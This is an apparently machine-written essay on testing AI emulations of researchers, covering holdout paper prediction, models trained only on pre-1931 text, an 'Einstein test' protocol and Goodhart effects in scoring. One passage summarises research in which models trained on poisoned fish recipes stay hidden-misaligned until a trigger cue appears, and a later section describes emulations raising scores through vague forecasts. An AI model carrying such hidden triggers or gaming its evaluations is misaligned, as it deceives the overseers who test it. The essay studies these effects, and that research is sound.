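The most basic objection is that the index measures how other people cited a paper, not how its author reasoned. If Brandvik releases a dataset that everyone cites without also citing the earlier work it references, it may score highly even though she assembled it by her usual method. Her correction may score poorly because anyone who discusses it will also cite the papers it corrects. The correction is the better test of an emulation, but of these measures, only surprisal under a forecaster that knows her record would reliably select it.

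### An attempt to autocomplete alignment papers

In 2026, a group of researchers measured how predictable real alignment papers are. To test whether language models have research taste, meaning a sense of which experiments are worth running, they hid most of a paper and asked models to "autocomplete" it.

They used four recent alignment papers. One reported training models on documents about the values they should have, and another tested whether models notice text that someone else has inserted into their answers. A third was about alignment during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The fourth, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), showed that a model can behave well in standard tests but badly when a question resembles its harmful training data.

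Claude Opus 4.8 split each paper into separate claims and removed all but the main one, along with any mention of the others in the abstract, introduction and appendix. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read what was left and proposed the missing experiments. Each proposal had to state what to change, what to measure and what the result would establish. Each model could submit up to 64 proposals per attempt and had four attempts at every budget.

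Opus 4.8 also judged the proposals. A hidden claim counted as recovered if at least one proposal described essentially the same experiment, not just a similar theme. The proposal didn't have to predict the right result. This table gives the average number of claims that the best model recovered with 64 proposals, and the number that at least one model recovered at any budget. For the pretraining paper, it leaves out two models that the experimenters suspected of having memorized the paper.

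| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Best model's average | Recovered by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on documents about values | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Noticing inserted text | 12 | 8.8 | 11 |
| Alignment during pretraining | 9 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Conditional misalignment | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

The results depended more on the choice of paper than on the choice of model. Together, the models recovered every hidden claim in one paper, though none had been built to imitate a particular researcher. Recovering the same claims would therefore have been no evidence that an emulation was faithful to the people who wrote that paper.

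The last column is a generous measure, however, because including an experiment somewhere in a long list is much easier than knowing which one to run. The column draws on 1,792 proposals per paper (seven models, four attempts per model and 64 proposals per attempt), before counting the smaller budgets. With only four proposals, the best model recovered an average of 2.2 of the 8 claims in the most predictable paper.

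### The connection that every model missed

The main claim the models saw from *Conditional misalignment* came from a recipe experiment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of harmless recipes and fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. One of these models gave no harmful answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

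The models recovered the two obvious follow-ups, which were to vary the proportion of harmful data and to try removing the problem with further safety training. No model recovered any of the other five hidden claims, which were about inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop a model from picking up a bad trait from its training data. Developers add an instruction that asks for the trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove the instruction after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works in several settings, but also that some other instructions could bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues built on this and found that even a harmless instruction to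 be truthful could bring it back.

The recipe experiment and inoculation prompting are related because both can leave misalignment hidden until the right cue appears. But someone who sees only the recipes has no particular reason to think of inoculation prompting. The task may also have discouraged it, because the experimenters asked for controls and follow-ups based on the paper's own models, datasets and methods. They acknowledge that their set-up may not have encouraged proposing such a different method.

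The technique may not have been in some of the models' training data. Tan and colleagues published in October 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in May. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 also missed the connection, and its training data ran to about January 2026.

The experimenters then revealed one of the inoculation claims and asked three of the models to find the rest. In about a quarter of the 35 attempts, a model proposed the nearest extension, applying the same method to another harmful dataset. One model, Claude Fable 5, also found a claim about training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. No model found the two deeper claims, which concerned whether the problem shrinks when a model trains on its own answers or on written-out reasoning, so the missing connection was only part of the difficulty.

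A model could miss these claims and still have good ideas. One suggested making the non-fish recipes poisonous instead, to see whether the effect depended on fish. Another suggested giving the trained model to a tester who knew nothing about the training data, to see whether the tester could find the trigger. Both are sensible experiments that weren't in the paper. The experimenters hoped to learn about taste, which is closer to capability, but the test measured fidelity, meaning agreement with a particular group of researchers.

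Daniel Tan was an author of both papers. The connection was surprising to a forecaster that saw only the recipe experiment, but it would have been much less surprising to one that also had Tan's earlier papers. An emulation of Tan might have found the connection by remembering his previous project, without reasoning as he does. The team should therefore check how surprising a target is to a forecaster given the person's recent papers and, for coauthored work, the coauthors' papers too.

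Commenters found several weaknesses. The experimenters had reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had memorized a paper that came out in December. A commenter pointed out that this was hardly possible, and the experimenters agreed that asking models whether they recognized the paper was not a good check. They then asked models to name the authors from the title alone. No model could name any author of the supposedly memorized paper. Three models named every author of *Conditional misalignment* except the first, Dubiński, apparently because the other four had worked together before.

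This suggests that the models could guess who would write such a paper, including Tan, without guessing what they would do in it. But the evidence is weak because the author test was separate from the proposals.

The same commenter didn't think memorization had distorted the results, and was more concerned about the small number of papers and attempts and whether better prompts would have improved the models' performance. The commenter also doubted that most papers consist of a main finding and the experiments needed to support it. Some papers could reasonably have gone in many directions, which makes it hard to grade a model that chooses a different one. A fairer test might include only the experiments researchers would have to run to establish the main claim. That would make the grading more reliable but remove the leaps that make a target surprising.

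The experiment also has models complete a paper rather than predict the next one. The models already had the main claim, much as GPT-5 had the key references in PreScience, and choosing a main claim may be the hardest part of research. The results show that some parts of a paper are much harder to predict than others, but not that an emulation of one of the authors would predict the hard parts any better.

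### Surprises that come from outside

One objection to surprising targets is that the surprise may come from something other than the researcher's own thinking. Brandvik made her correction because a statistician joined her group. Even a perfect copy of her at the end of 2024 could not have known that the statistician would join, so the team would be marking it down for failing to predict someone else's decision.

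Such changes of direction are common. *LitPivot* (2026) analyzed meeting notes from four completed computer science projects and found 21 changes of direction prompted by existing literature. Researchers made nine of these changes to set their idea apart from earlier work and twelve to bring it into line with that work. Unexpected results, reviewers and new colleagues would prompt more changes. Pandey and colleagues also found that literature new to a researcher is harder to predict from that researcher's record.

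The best reply is to tell the emulation about the events. The team tells it that the statistician has joined and what she said about the data, then asks what Brandvik does next. This is a better question because a lab that uses the emulation will also give it new information and want to know how Brandvik would react.

The events may give away the answer. A message such as "your test set contains rewordings of your training set" leaves little to predict. To limit this, the team should supply everything of the same kind from the period, including the messages Brandvik ignored and the papers she read but never used. The emulation then has to work out which messages and papers would have changed her mind. The trend forecaster should get the same material. If its score rises as much as the emulation's, the events themselves revealed most of the answer.

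To judge how much anyone could have predicted, the team also needs the self-prediction ceiling, which is how well Brandvik herself could have predicted her later work at the cutoff. At the end of 2024, the team asks her to write down what she expects to publish, seals her answer and later scores it in the same way as the emulation's. Suppose that on a surprising paper the trend forecaster scores 15 out of 100, the emulation 24 and Brandvik 30. The emulation has then covered 9 of the 15 points between the trend forecaster's score and Brandvik's, which is a better result than 24 out of 100 suggests.

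Her forecast isn't a strict upper limit on the emulation's accuracy, because people are often wrong about their own plans and an emulation might predict Brandvik better than she predicts herself. That would make it a good forecaster of her behaviour but wouldn't show that it thinks as she does. Still, the team can't reasonably call the emulation unfaithful for missing something that Brandvik missed too.

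The ceiling is hard to measure afterwards, because if the team asks Brandvik in 2026 what she would have predicted in 2024, she already knows what happened. Old grant proposals and research plans could substitute, although researchers write proposals partly to please funders. The ceiling is also hard to measure once the team supplies events, because Brandvik has already lived through them. The team could ask her in advance what she would do if, say, a colleague found a flaw in her data, and put the same question to the emulation. But this only works for events somebody thought to ask about.

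### Choosing the targets before seeing the results

Another objection is that people recognise a break with the past only in hindsight. Once the team has read all of Brandvik's later papers and the emulation's predictions, it can easily persuade itself that the papers the emulation got right were the surprising ones. This can happen without dishonesty, because most papers are unusual in some respect and the team can choose which respect counts.

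The remedy is to fix the selection rule before anyone opens the later papers. The team writes down which forecaster will measure surprisal, which questions the forecaster will answer, and how many bits make a paper surprising. Someone who hasn't seen the emulation's predictions then applies the rule. The team reports the results for every paper, so readers can see whether the chosen ones were exceptional. The disruption index can't be used this way for recent work because the citations it depends on don't exist yet.

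### How little a few papers can show

The hardest objection to answer is that most people produce very few surprising papers. *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* compared the first eight papers of 14,715 physicists with their last eight, using the same kind of distance as *Science Utopia* but with topic codes instead of embeddings. Most of the physicists had changed their interests little, and the share of physicists fell exponentially as the size of the change grew. This measures changes of topic, so it would miss changes of mind like Brandvik's, but it suggests that big departures are rare.

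Suppose Brandvik has three surprising papers and the emulation predicts two of them. Its observed success rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate, p, runs from about 9% to 99%. The lower limit is the value of p at which the emulation would predict at least two of the three papers only 2.5% of the time. The chance of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.09. The upper limit is the value of p at which it would predict at most two papers only 2.5% of the time. The chance of that is 1 − p³, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.99.

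An emulation could have produced this result whether it almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If each question had ten possible answers, as in MirrorMind's test, the interval would include 10%, the score expected from random guessing.

With 12 hits out of 20, the success rate is slightly lower, at 60%, but the interval narrows to about 36 to 81%. The team could then rule out guessing, but it still wouldn't know whether the emulation is right most of the time. Twenty surprising papers are also a lot for one person. If one in ten of Brandvik's papers is surprising and she publishes three a year, she would need about 67 years to write them.

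The team could get more evidence from each paper by asking about several decisions, such as the question, the method and the data, but the answers would not be independent. An emulation that predicts Brandvik will correct her data splits will probably also get the method and the finding right, so three correct answers about one paper are weaker evidence than one correct answer about each of three papers.

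The better reply is to pool results across researchers, as with routine papers. Twelve hits from 20 people would show that the method of building emulations can capture more than a trend, provided that the trend forecasters did much worse on the same papers. The lab would still have only two hits out of three for Brandvik's emulation. The team could pool many more surprising papers from past science, including its most famous breakthroughs, if it can build a model whose training data doesn't reveal how they turned out.

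## Rerunning past breakthroughs from an old cutoff

The most surprising target for prediction is a conceptual revolution, such as general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Brandvik may never have an idea on that scale, but the history of science contains several. A team could train a model only on text written before one of them and test whether the model makes the same discovery.

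### General relativity from a 1911 cutoff

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity on its own. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

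The cutoff date determines what a rerun would test. A central idea of general relativity is that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Someone in a sealed elevator can't tell whether it is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein had this idea in 1907 and put it in a review article he wrote that year, so a model with all the physics of 1911 would already have it. That model would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein until November 1915. A model with a 1906 cutoff would have to find both the idea and the equations.

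A protocol that appeared in May 2026, under the name of the Einstein test, turns the proposal into a procedure:

1. Developers give a testing team the design of their system and its training procedure.
2. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough without telling the developers in advance. It collects everything known before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system learns only from this collection and can consult it during the test.
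3. The testing team tells the system which problems the scientists of the time couldn't solve.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment, they supply the data, provided that scientists of the time had the data or could have obtained it. If not, the system can design another experiment, and the experts have to carry it out.

The run ends when the system submits an answer or stops without one. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

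The third step is risky because the testers already know the breakthrough. Their description of the problem can act as a "guiding hand" if it highlights facts whose importance became clear only later. The protocol's own example has this problem. One suggested task for special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and light, is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody in 1904 had seen a moving clock run slow. Einstein derived the effect from his theory, so the task gives away part of the answer.

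The research assistants can give away answers too. General relativity predicts how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and astronomers first confirmed the prediction during an eclipse in 1919. If the experts decide that this measurement was possible in 1911 and supply the result, the system gets evidence that Einstein didn't have.

In a forward-looking version of the protocol, a system that has reproduced old breakthroughs receives all current knowledge and tries to produce new ones. The argument is that past success is the best predictor of future success, which assumes that future breakthroughs will resemble past ones.

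Testers should also include puzzles that did not lead to a revolution, for the same reason that the team should score some of Brandvik's ordinary papers. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune after Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the explanation turned out to be general relativity. A fair test would include Uranus's orbit as well as Mercury's.

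### Models that have read only old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running such a test. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters (learned numerical values) and was first trained on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, describes the further training. Hla trained the model on physics texts and then on examples of good responses. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to get it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

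The card gives this version a physics score of 0.58 but doesn't give the scale. A Chinese newspaper article by 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes some of the answers. Given the photoelectric effect, the model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. Hla also gave it the elevator thought experiment. Most of its attempts failed, and it usually imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning.

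Hla gave the model a lot of guidance. He knew how physics turned out, chose observations that had mattered, and trained the model to explain why its existing physics failed on them. A physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many odd results called for a new theory. The elevator is an even bigger hint, because thinking of it was part of Einstein's discovery.

The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, its makers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They don't report trying this, but they did measure how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise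 rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Levine and colleagues also asked models trained on pre-1931 text to write programs in Python, a modern programming language, after showing them a few examples. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a small share of the problems. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions, but they say the skill is still far from notable.

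A third model has a cutoff close to the one Hassabis proposed. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dating from 1700 to 1913. They tested its general abilities and whether its knowledge stopped at the cutoff, but not whether it could make discoveries. Across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, the model's measured surprise was higher for events after its cutoff, while a modern model's stayed comparatively flat. Luo and colleagues conclude that the cutoff is real, but add that removing every trace of later text remains difficult.

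Keeping modern knowledge out of a model is difficult. Talkie picked up facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because some modern documents in its training data carried the wrong date or old ones had modern introductions. Modern influence also enters when developers train a text predictor to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge Talkie's answers during this training, and an earlier version ended up answering in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each training answer to use only words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words.

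### A weak model or a hard task

These models are so weak that their failures show little about revolutions. Luo and colleagues gave several models two sets of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, before physics training | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
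| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Hla's physics training may have helped, but a model that starts at that level can't be expected to make a revolutionary discovery.

Small size can't be the main reason, because Qwen3-4B has fewer parameters than TypewriterLM or Talkie and does much better. The comparison is a little unfair, since some questions assume modern knowledge and Qwen may have seen similar ones. For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of Talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at basic language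 understanding and arithmetic.

Much of the remaining gap may come from the quality of the text, since the software that scans old books makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

The training text is another handicap. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from library books, and 0.13% comes from its collection of scientific papers. Einstein also published his early papers in German, while the model was trained on English. A physicist of 1913 who had read so little current research would have had trouble following the debate about gravity, let alone settling it.

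More historical text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be much better than Talkie but still far behind the models that now do research.

To learn whether the task itself is the obstacle, a team would need to give the same model easier tasks from the same period. The team could give it Einstein's principles and ask it to derive their consequences, or ask it to predict routine physics papers from 1914. If the model failed at these too, its failure to find general relativity would not be evidence that revolutionary discoveries are especially hard for it. If it did well at them but still missed general relativity, the revolutionary step would be the more likely obstacle, and the team could test whether larger models manage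 it.

### Hiding what a modern model already knows

A strong modern model doesn't have these weaknesses, but its training data includes accounts of Einstein's work. One possible solution is to disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of this approach on an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model was given two competing accounts of the same findings and had to pick the one that reinterpreted them. For example, Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein used much the same equations for moving bodies, but Lorentz kept the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, while Einstein took the equations to describe time itself.

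Two other episodes came from history. One was about whether distant exploding stars look faint because of dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, or because of grey dust. The other was about whether some strange crystals were quasicrystals, which are ordered but never repeat, or ordinary crystals that had grown together. The experimenters constructed the remaining two episodes themselves. They ran every episode twelve times under each of three conditions. In the first, they kept the real names. In the second, they replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. In the third, they removed those statistics as well. Guessing would get 50%.

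| Episode | Real names | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All episodes | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The disguise failed completely for relativity, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is so well known that the model could recognise it whatever the letters stood for. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 disguised trials with statistics and 20 of 48 without statistics.

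The experimenters conclude that on these episodes the model behaves as though it is recalling the answer rather than judging the evidence. Recall is a natural explanation for the quasicrystal results, but not for the constructed episodes, where real names raised accuracy from 25% to 83% even though there was no history to recall. Names also carry meaning that helps with reasoning. A physicist might do badly too if someone replaced "mass" and "time" with arbitrary labels. The experiment therefore shows that a score on a famous episode can collapse when the names are disguised, but not how much of the original score came from memory. It used only five episodes and one fairly small model, so it also provides little evidence about stronger systems.

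Another solution is to invent the science. In *Unsatz* (2026), AI agents investigate constructed worlds and write programs to describe their laws, and hidden tests check the programs. The agents often tried a familiar law but usually settled on something else. In 449 of 717 episodes, at least one program matched a named law under a loose comparison, but only 68 of the 692 final programs matched one. Of those 68, 19 (28%) passed, compared with 211 (34%) of the other 624.

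So the agents could find laws that they had not simply copied from a textbook. But in their worlds they had data to fit and a test of success, while the dispute about Einstein is over what to do when the data hardly conflict with existing theory.

### The jump to new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a better model with cleaner data would still fail. The title refers to a diagram in one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result. He argues that language models have no mechanism for abduction.

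Zahavy's argument against induction is that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error left to reduce. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and experiments had shown that inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals gravitational mass to within one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy adds that a system looking for the simplest description of the data would probably have added a planet before it tried curved space.

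Deduction can't supply the missing step because it needs premises. Zahavy grants that an AI system might notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, fits badly with field theories. He also thinks that a modern model given Einstein's 1915 physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures make that easier to believe. But he doubts that it could choose those assumptions. He argues that Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences such as falling, so AI may need models of the physical world that can simulate such experiences.

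An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which 张 also describes, supports the part about induction. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model made good predictions, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system instead of the one simple law that governed them all.

But that doesn't make models "structurally incapable" of abduction, as Zahavy claims it does. A model that learned by reducing prediction errors can later be given other goals, such as removing a conflict between two theories. By Zahavy's own account, such a conflict motivated Einstein, and an AI system might notice it too. It could then propose many possible principles and discard those that contradict known results. Only experiments can show whether it would ever propose the right one, and the models needed for a fair test don't exist.

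*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two replies that question whether the jump to general relativity requires a body. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. He treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle called the graviton and got most of the way by deduction. Einstein's thought experiment therefore wasn't the only way to general relativity, but a model with a 1911 cutoff couldn't necessarily have taken Feynman's route, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet.

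Farmer's reply is more useful for the 1911 test. He argues that some abduction means recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, and that a diagram or other shared representation can reveal this without any physical experience. Einstein's idea may be an example, because it treats inertial and gravitational mass as one thing. Physics books covered both masses, so a model could in principle have made the connection from text.

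Balani and Panda agree that a body isn't necessary, but they think a language model with fixed parameters lacks any pressure to revise a wrong theory, because it suffers no physical consequences for holding one. Their example of such pressure is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, and they argue that Planck gave up its assumptions because the consequences of keeping them were too serious. As evidence about language models, they cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the uncertainty in their outputs hardly changed.

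The history doesn't fit this argument well. Planck found his radiation formula by adjusting an older one to new measurements, and only then looked for assumptions that would justify it. The infinite-energy problem became famous later. Data helped lead him to the new idea, so his case is less of a pure jump than Balani and Panda suggest. The results on uncertainty show that models can be wrong without becoming less sure, which is a defect in a researcher, but they don't show that the remedy has to be a physical penalty. Developers can also penalise errors in training, or have an agent drop any theory that predicts something impossible.

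### Discovery and facts that appear only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, offers a way to measure part of what is in dispute. It starts from a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 200 of those facts appear only once, the chance that the next document states a fact not found in the first 1,000 is about 200/1,000, or 20%. If nearly every fact had appeared many times, there would probably be little left to find.

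Earlier work used this share to estimate how often a model will make false statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries also have to come from what the training data doesn't contain. They define a frontier of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling. Given the data, each has a probability of being true between α and β. If the model is well calibrated and the sample is large, the expected probability that it produces a discovery lies roughly between these limits:

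α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ probability of a discovery ≤ βμ

Here μ is the share of one-off facts, and ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the limits are 1% and 10%. Along with its discoveries, the model makes false statements on the frontier, one for every discovery if half of its statements there are true.

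Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models on datasets with different shares of one-off facts. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer from after the model's knowledge cutoff. More one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries, and greater variety in the training data didn't explain the effect. The link weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less calibrated. This might matter for Brandvik's emulation, since a team with only thirty papers may be tempted to train on them many times.

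These results count against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence against Zahavy, because every answer was a new entry in a familiar format and the prompt specified what it had to achieve. By contrast, someone in 1906 could have stated the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in ordinary words, but they could also have written countless false sentences about gravity. For the theory to apply, the physics of the time must have made the equivalence more plausible than the false sentences, and Zahavy and his critics disagree about whether it did. Counting one-off facts wouldn't have helped either, since physicists had known for centuries that inertial and gravitational mass were equal.

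### Finding relativity without being like Einstein

Suppose that a model with a 1911 cutoff does find general relativity. In one common form, the equations are:

R_ik − ½g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side of the equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes matter and energy. A model that produced these equations would pass the Einstein test however it found them. It might have imagined an elevator, as Einstein did, taken a route closer to Feynman's, or tried thousands of equations and kept the one that explained Mercury's orbit. The mathematician David Hilbert was also racing to find the equations in November 1915, so even a model that worked like a human might resemble Hilbert more than Einstein. Passing would therefore be impressive evidence of the model's capability, but almost no evidence that it emulates Einstein faithfully.

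Einstein's mistakes would be a better test of fidelity. In 1913, he and Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations. They then wrongly concluded that these didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging, and published a worse theory. Einstein took two more years to find the right equations. A faithful emulation with a cutoff at the end of 1912 should therefore predict the worse theory. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find and remove the false assumption behind it. Doing so would make a system a less faithful emulation of Einstein, even though its physics would be better than his was in 1913.

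To test fidelity, a team could start with a model trained only on text written up to 1912, then build an emulation of Einstein from his papers and letters and emulations of his contemporaries from theirs. The team would tell each emulation about outside events, such as Grossmann's help with the mathematics, and compare its predictions with Einstein's Zurich notebook, his 1913 paper and the four papers he submitted in November 1915. If the Einstein emulation predicted his mistakes and how he corrected them much better than the others did, it would have captured something specific to him. The team can't run this test yet because it needs a model that is good at physics but wasn't trained on any text about general relativity.

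## How an emulation can learn the test instead of the research

A team that has a holdout score will want to raise it. It might build many emulations of Brandvik and keep the one that best predicts her 2025 papers, or train one emulation with a reward for forecasts that resemble her later work. Either way, the score is no longer neutral evidence, because some of the team's work may have raised it without making the emulation more faithful.

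This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing for a measure can break its link with the goal. All four can happen in the holdout test, where the goal is fidelity and the measure is the score.

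### The luckiest of 200 emulations

The simplest way is selection on noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. Suppose the team combines five language models, eight sets of instructions and five random seeds to make 200 emulations, and scores each on ten targets. If every emulation has a true hit rate of 30%, their scores differ only by luck.

The chance that one particular emulation hits at least seven of the ten targets is:

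120(0.3)⁷(0.7)³ + 45(0.3)⁸(0.7)² + 10(0.3)⁹(0.7) + (0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0106

An emulation that gets 30% of targets right has about a 1% chance of scoring seven or more out of ten. If a team tests 200 such emulations, the probability that at least one scores that high is 1 − (1 − 0.0106)²⁰⁰, or about 88%. If the team reports only the best scorer, it will probably announce a hit rate of 70% or more for an emulation that will get about 30% of the next targets right.

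The calculation assumes that the emulations succeed and fail independently. Emulations built on the same language model will tend to make the same mistakes, so 200 of them amount to fewer than 200 separate tries, which makes a high score by luck less likely. But if several targets come from the same paper, one lucky guess can produce several hits, which makes high scores more likely.

Selection can still help when the emulations' true hit rates differ. Suppose ten of the 200 have a true hit rate of 60% and the other 190 are still at 30%. On average, about four of the ten and two of the 190 will score seven or more. The true hit rate of these high scorers averages about 50%, which is much better than the 31.5% average for all 200 but well below the 70% or more that they scored.

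*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to mark down a high score. But to use it, the team would need to know roughly how many good emulations it started with, which is what the test was meant to find out.

### Broad forecasts match more papers

A score can also track fidelity over the range the team has seen but not at higher values, which is called extremal Goodhart. Suppose Brandvik rates the fidelity of some early forecasts, and her ratings are always about 10 points below the holdout score. Above a score of 60, however, the emulation can gain points only by making its forecasts vaguer, and her ratings would be 40 points below the score. Raising the score from 60 to 80 would then lower fidelity from 50 to 40. The team wouldn't notice if it had checked only scores up to 60.

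Vagueness helps an emulation pass the test because a forecast such as "Brandvik will test whether her probe works in a new setting" fits almost anything she might publish. The best data on vague forecasts come from IdeaForecastBench, the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* It covers 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, for a total of 624 episodes. In each episode, a model reads earlier papers on the topic and writes five ideas. For each idea, a search finds the ten most similar papers from the rest of the cutoff month and the next three months. A second language model then judges whether any of them matches, scoring agreement on the problem, the method and the specific idea.

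The main measure, Hit@5, is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas matches a later paper. The study compared forecasts based on up to 20 recent abstracts with forecasts based on a one-paragraph summary of the literature. A model that was not shown the later papers also rated a sample of the forecasts for breadth, from 0 to 12.

| Forecasting model | Hit@5 from abstracts | Hit@5 from a summary | Breadth of forecasts from a summary |
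|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.756 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.949 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.615 | 0.954 | 6.48 |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, found a match in 95% of episodes when it worked from a summary. It beat GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were much broader. Across the whole sample, the broadest forecasts matched a later paper 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the narrowest.

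Breadth may not explain the whole lead. When the researchers required closer agreement on the specific idea, Qwen2.5-7B's advantage over GPT-4.1 fell only from 0.192 to 0.163. But they note that a judge can give a broad forecast full marks for specificity if a paper happens to fit it well. The stricter rule therefore doesn't remove the effect of breadth, and they say they can't tell how much of the advantage comes from it.

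The results show that a model can raise its score by being vague, and training that rewards matches would be likely to teach it to do so. They don't show a model becoming vague through such training, because nobody had trained Qwen2.5 to do well on this benchmark and its predictions were broader to begin with.

The choice of judge also changed the results. A forecaster that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.545 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.296 with Qwen3.5-9B. Part of that drop was due to a technical fault. In 72 of the 624 episodes, all of the Qwen model's judgements failed. Those failures can explain at most 0.12 of the 0.25 difference, though partial failures in other episodes may explain more. With the same change of judge, the score for GPT-4.1 working from summaries rose from 0.756 to 0.822. A team that can choose its judge after seeing such results has another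 way to select on noise.

### Copying the signs of fidelity

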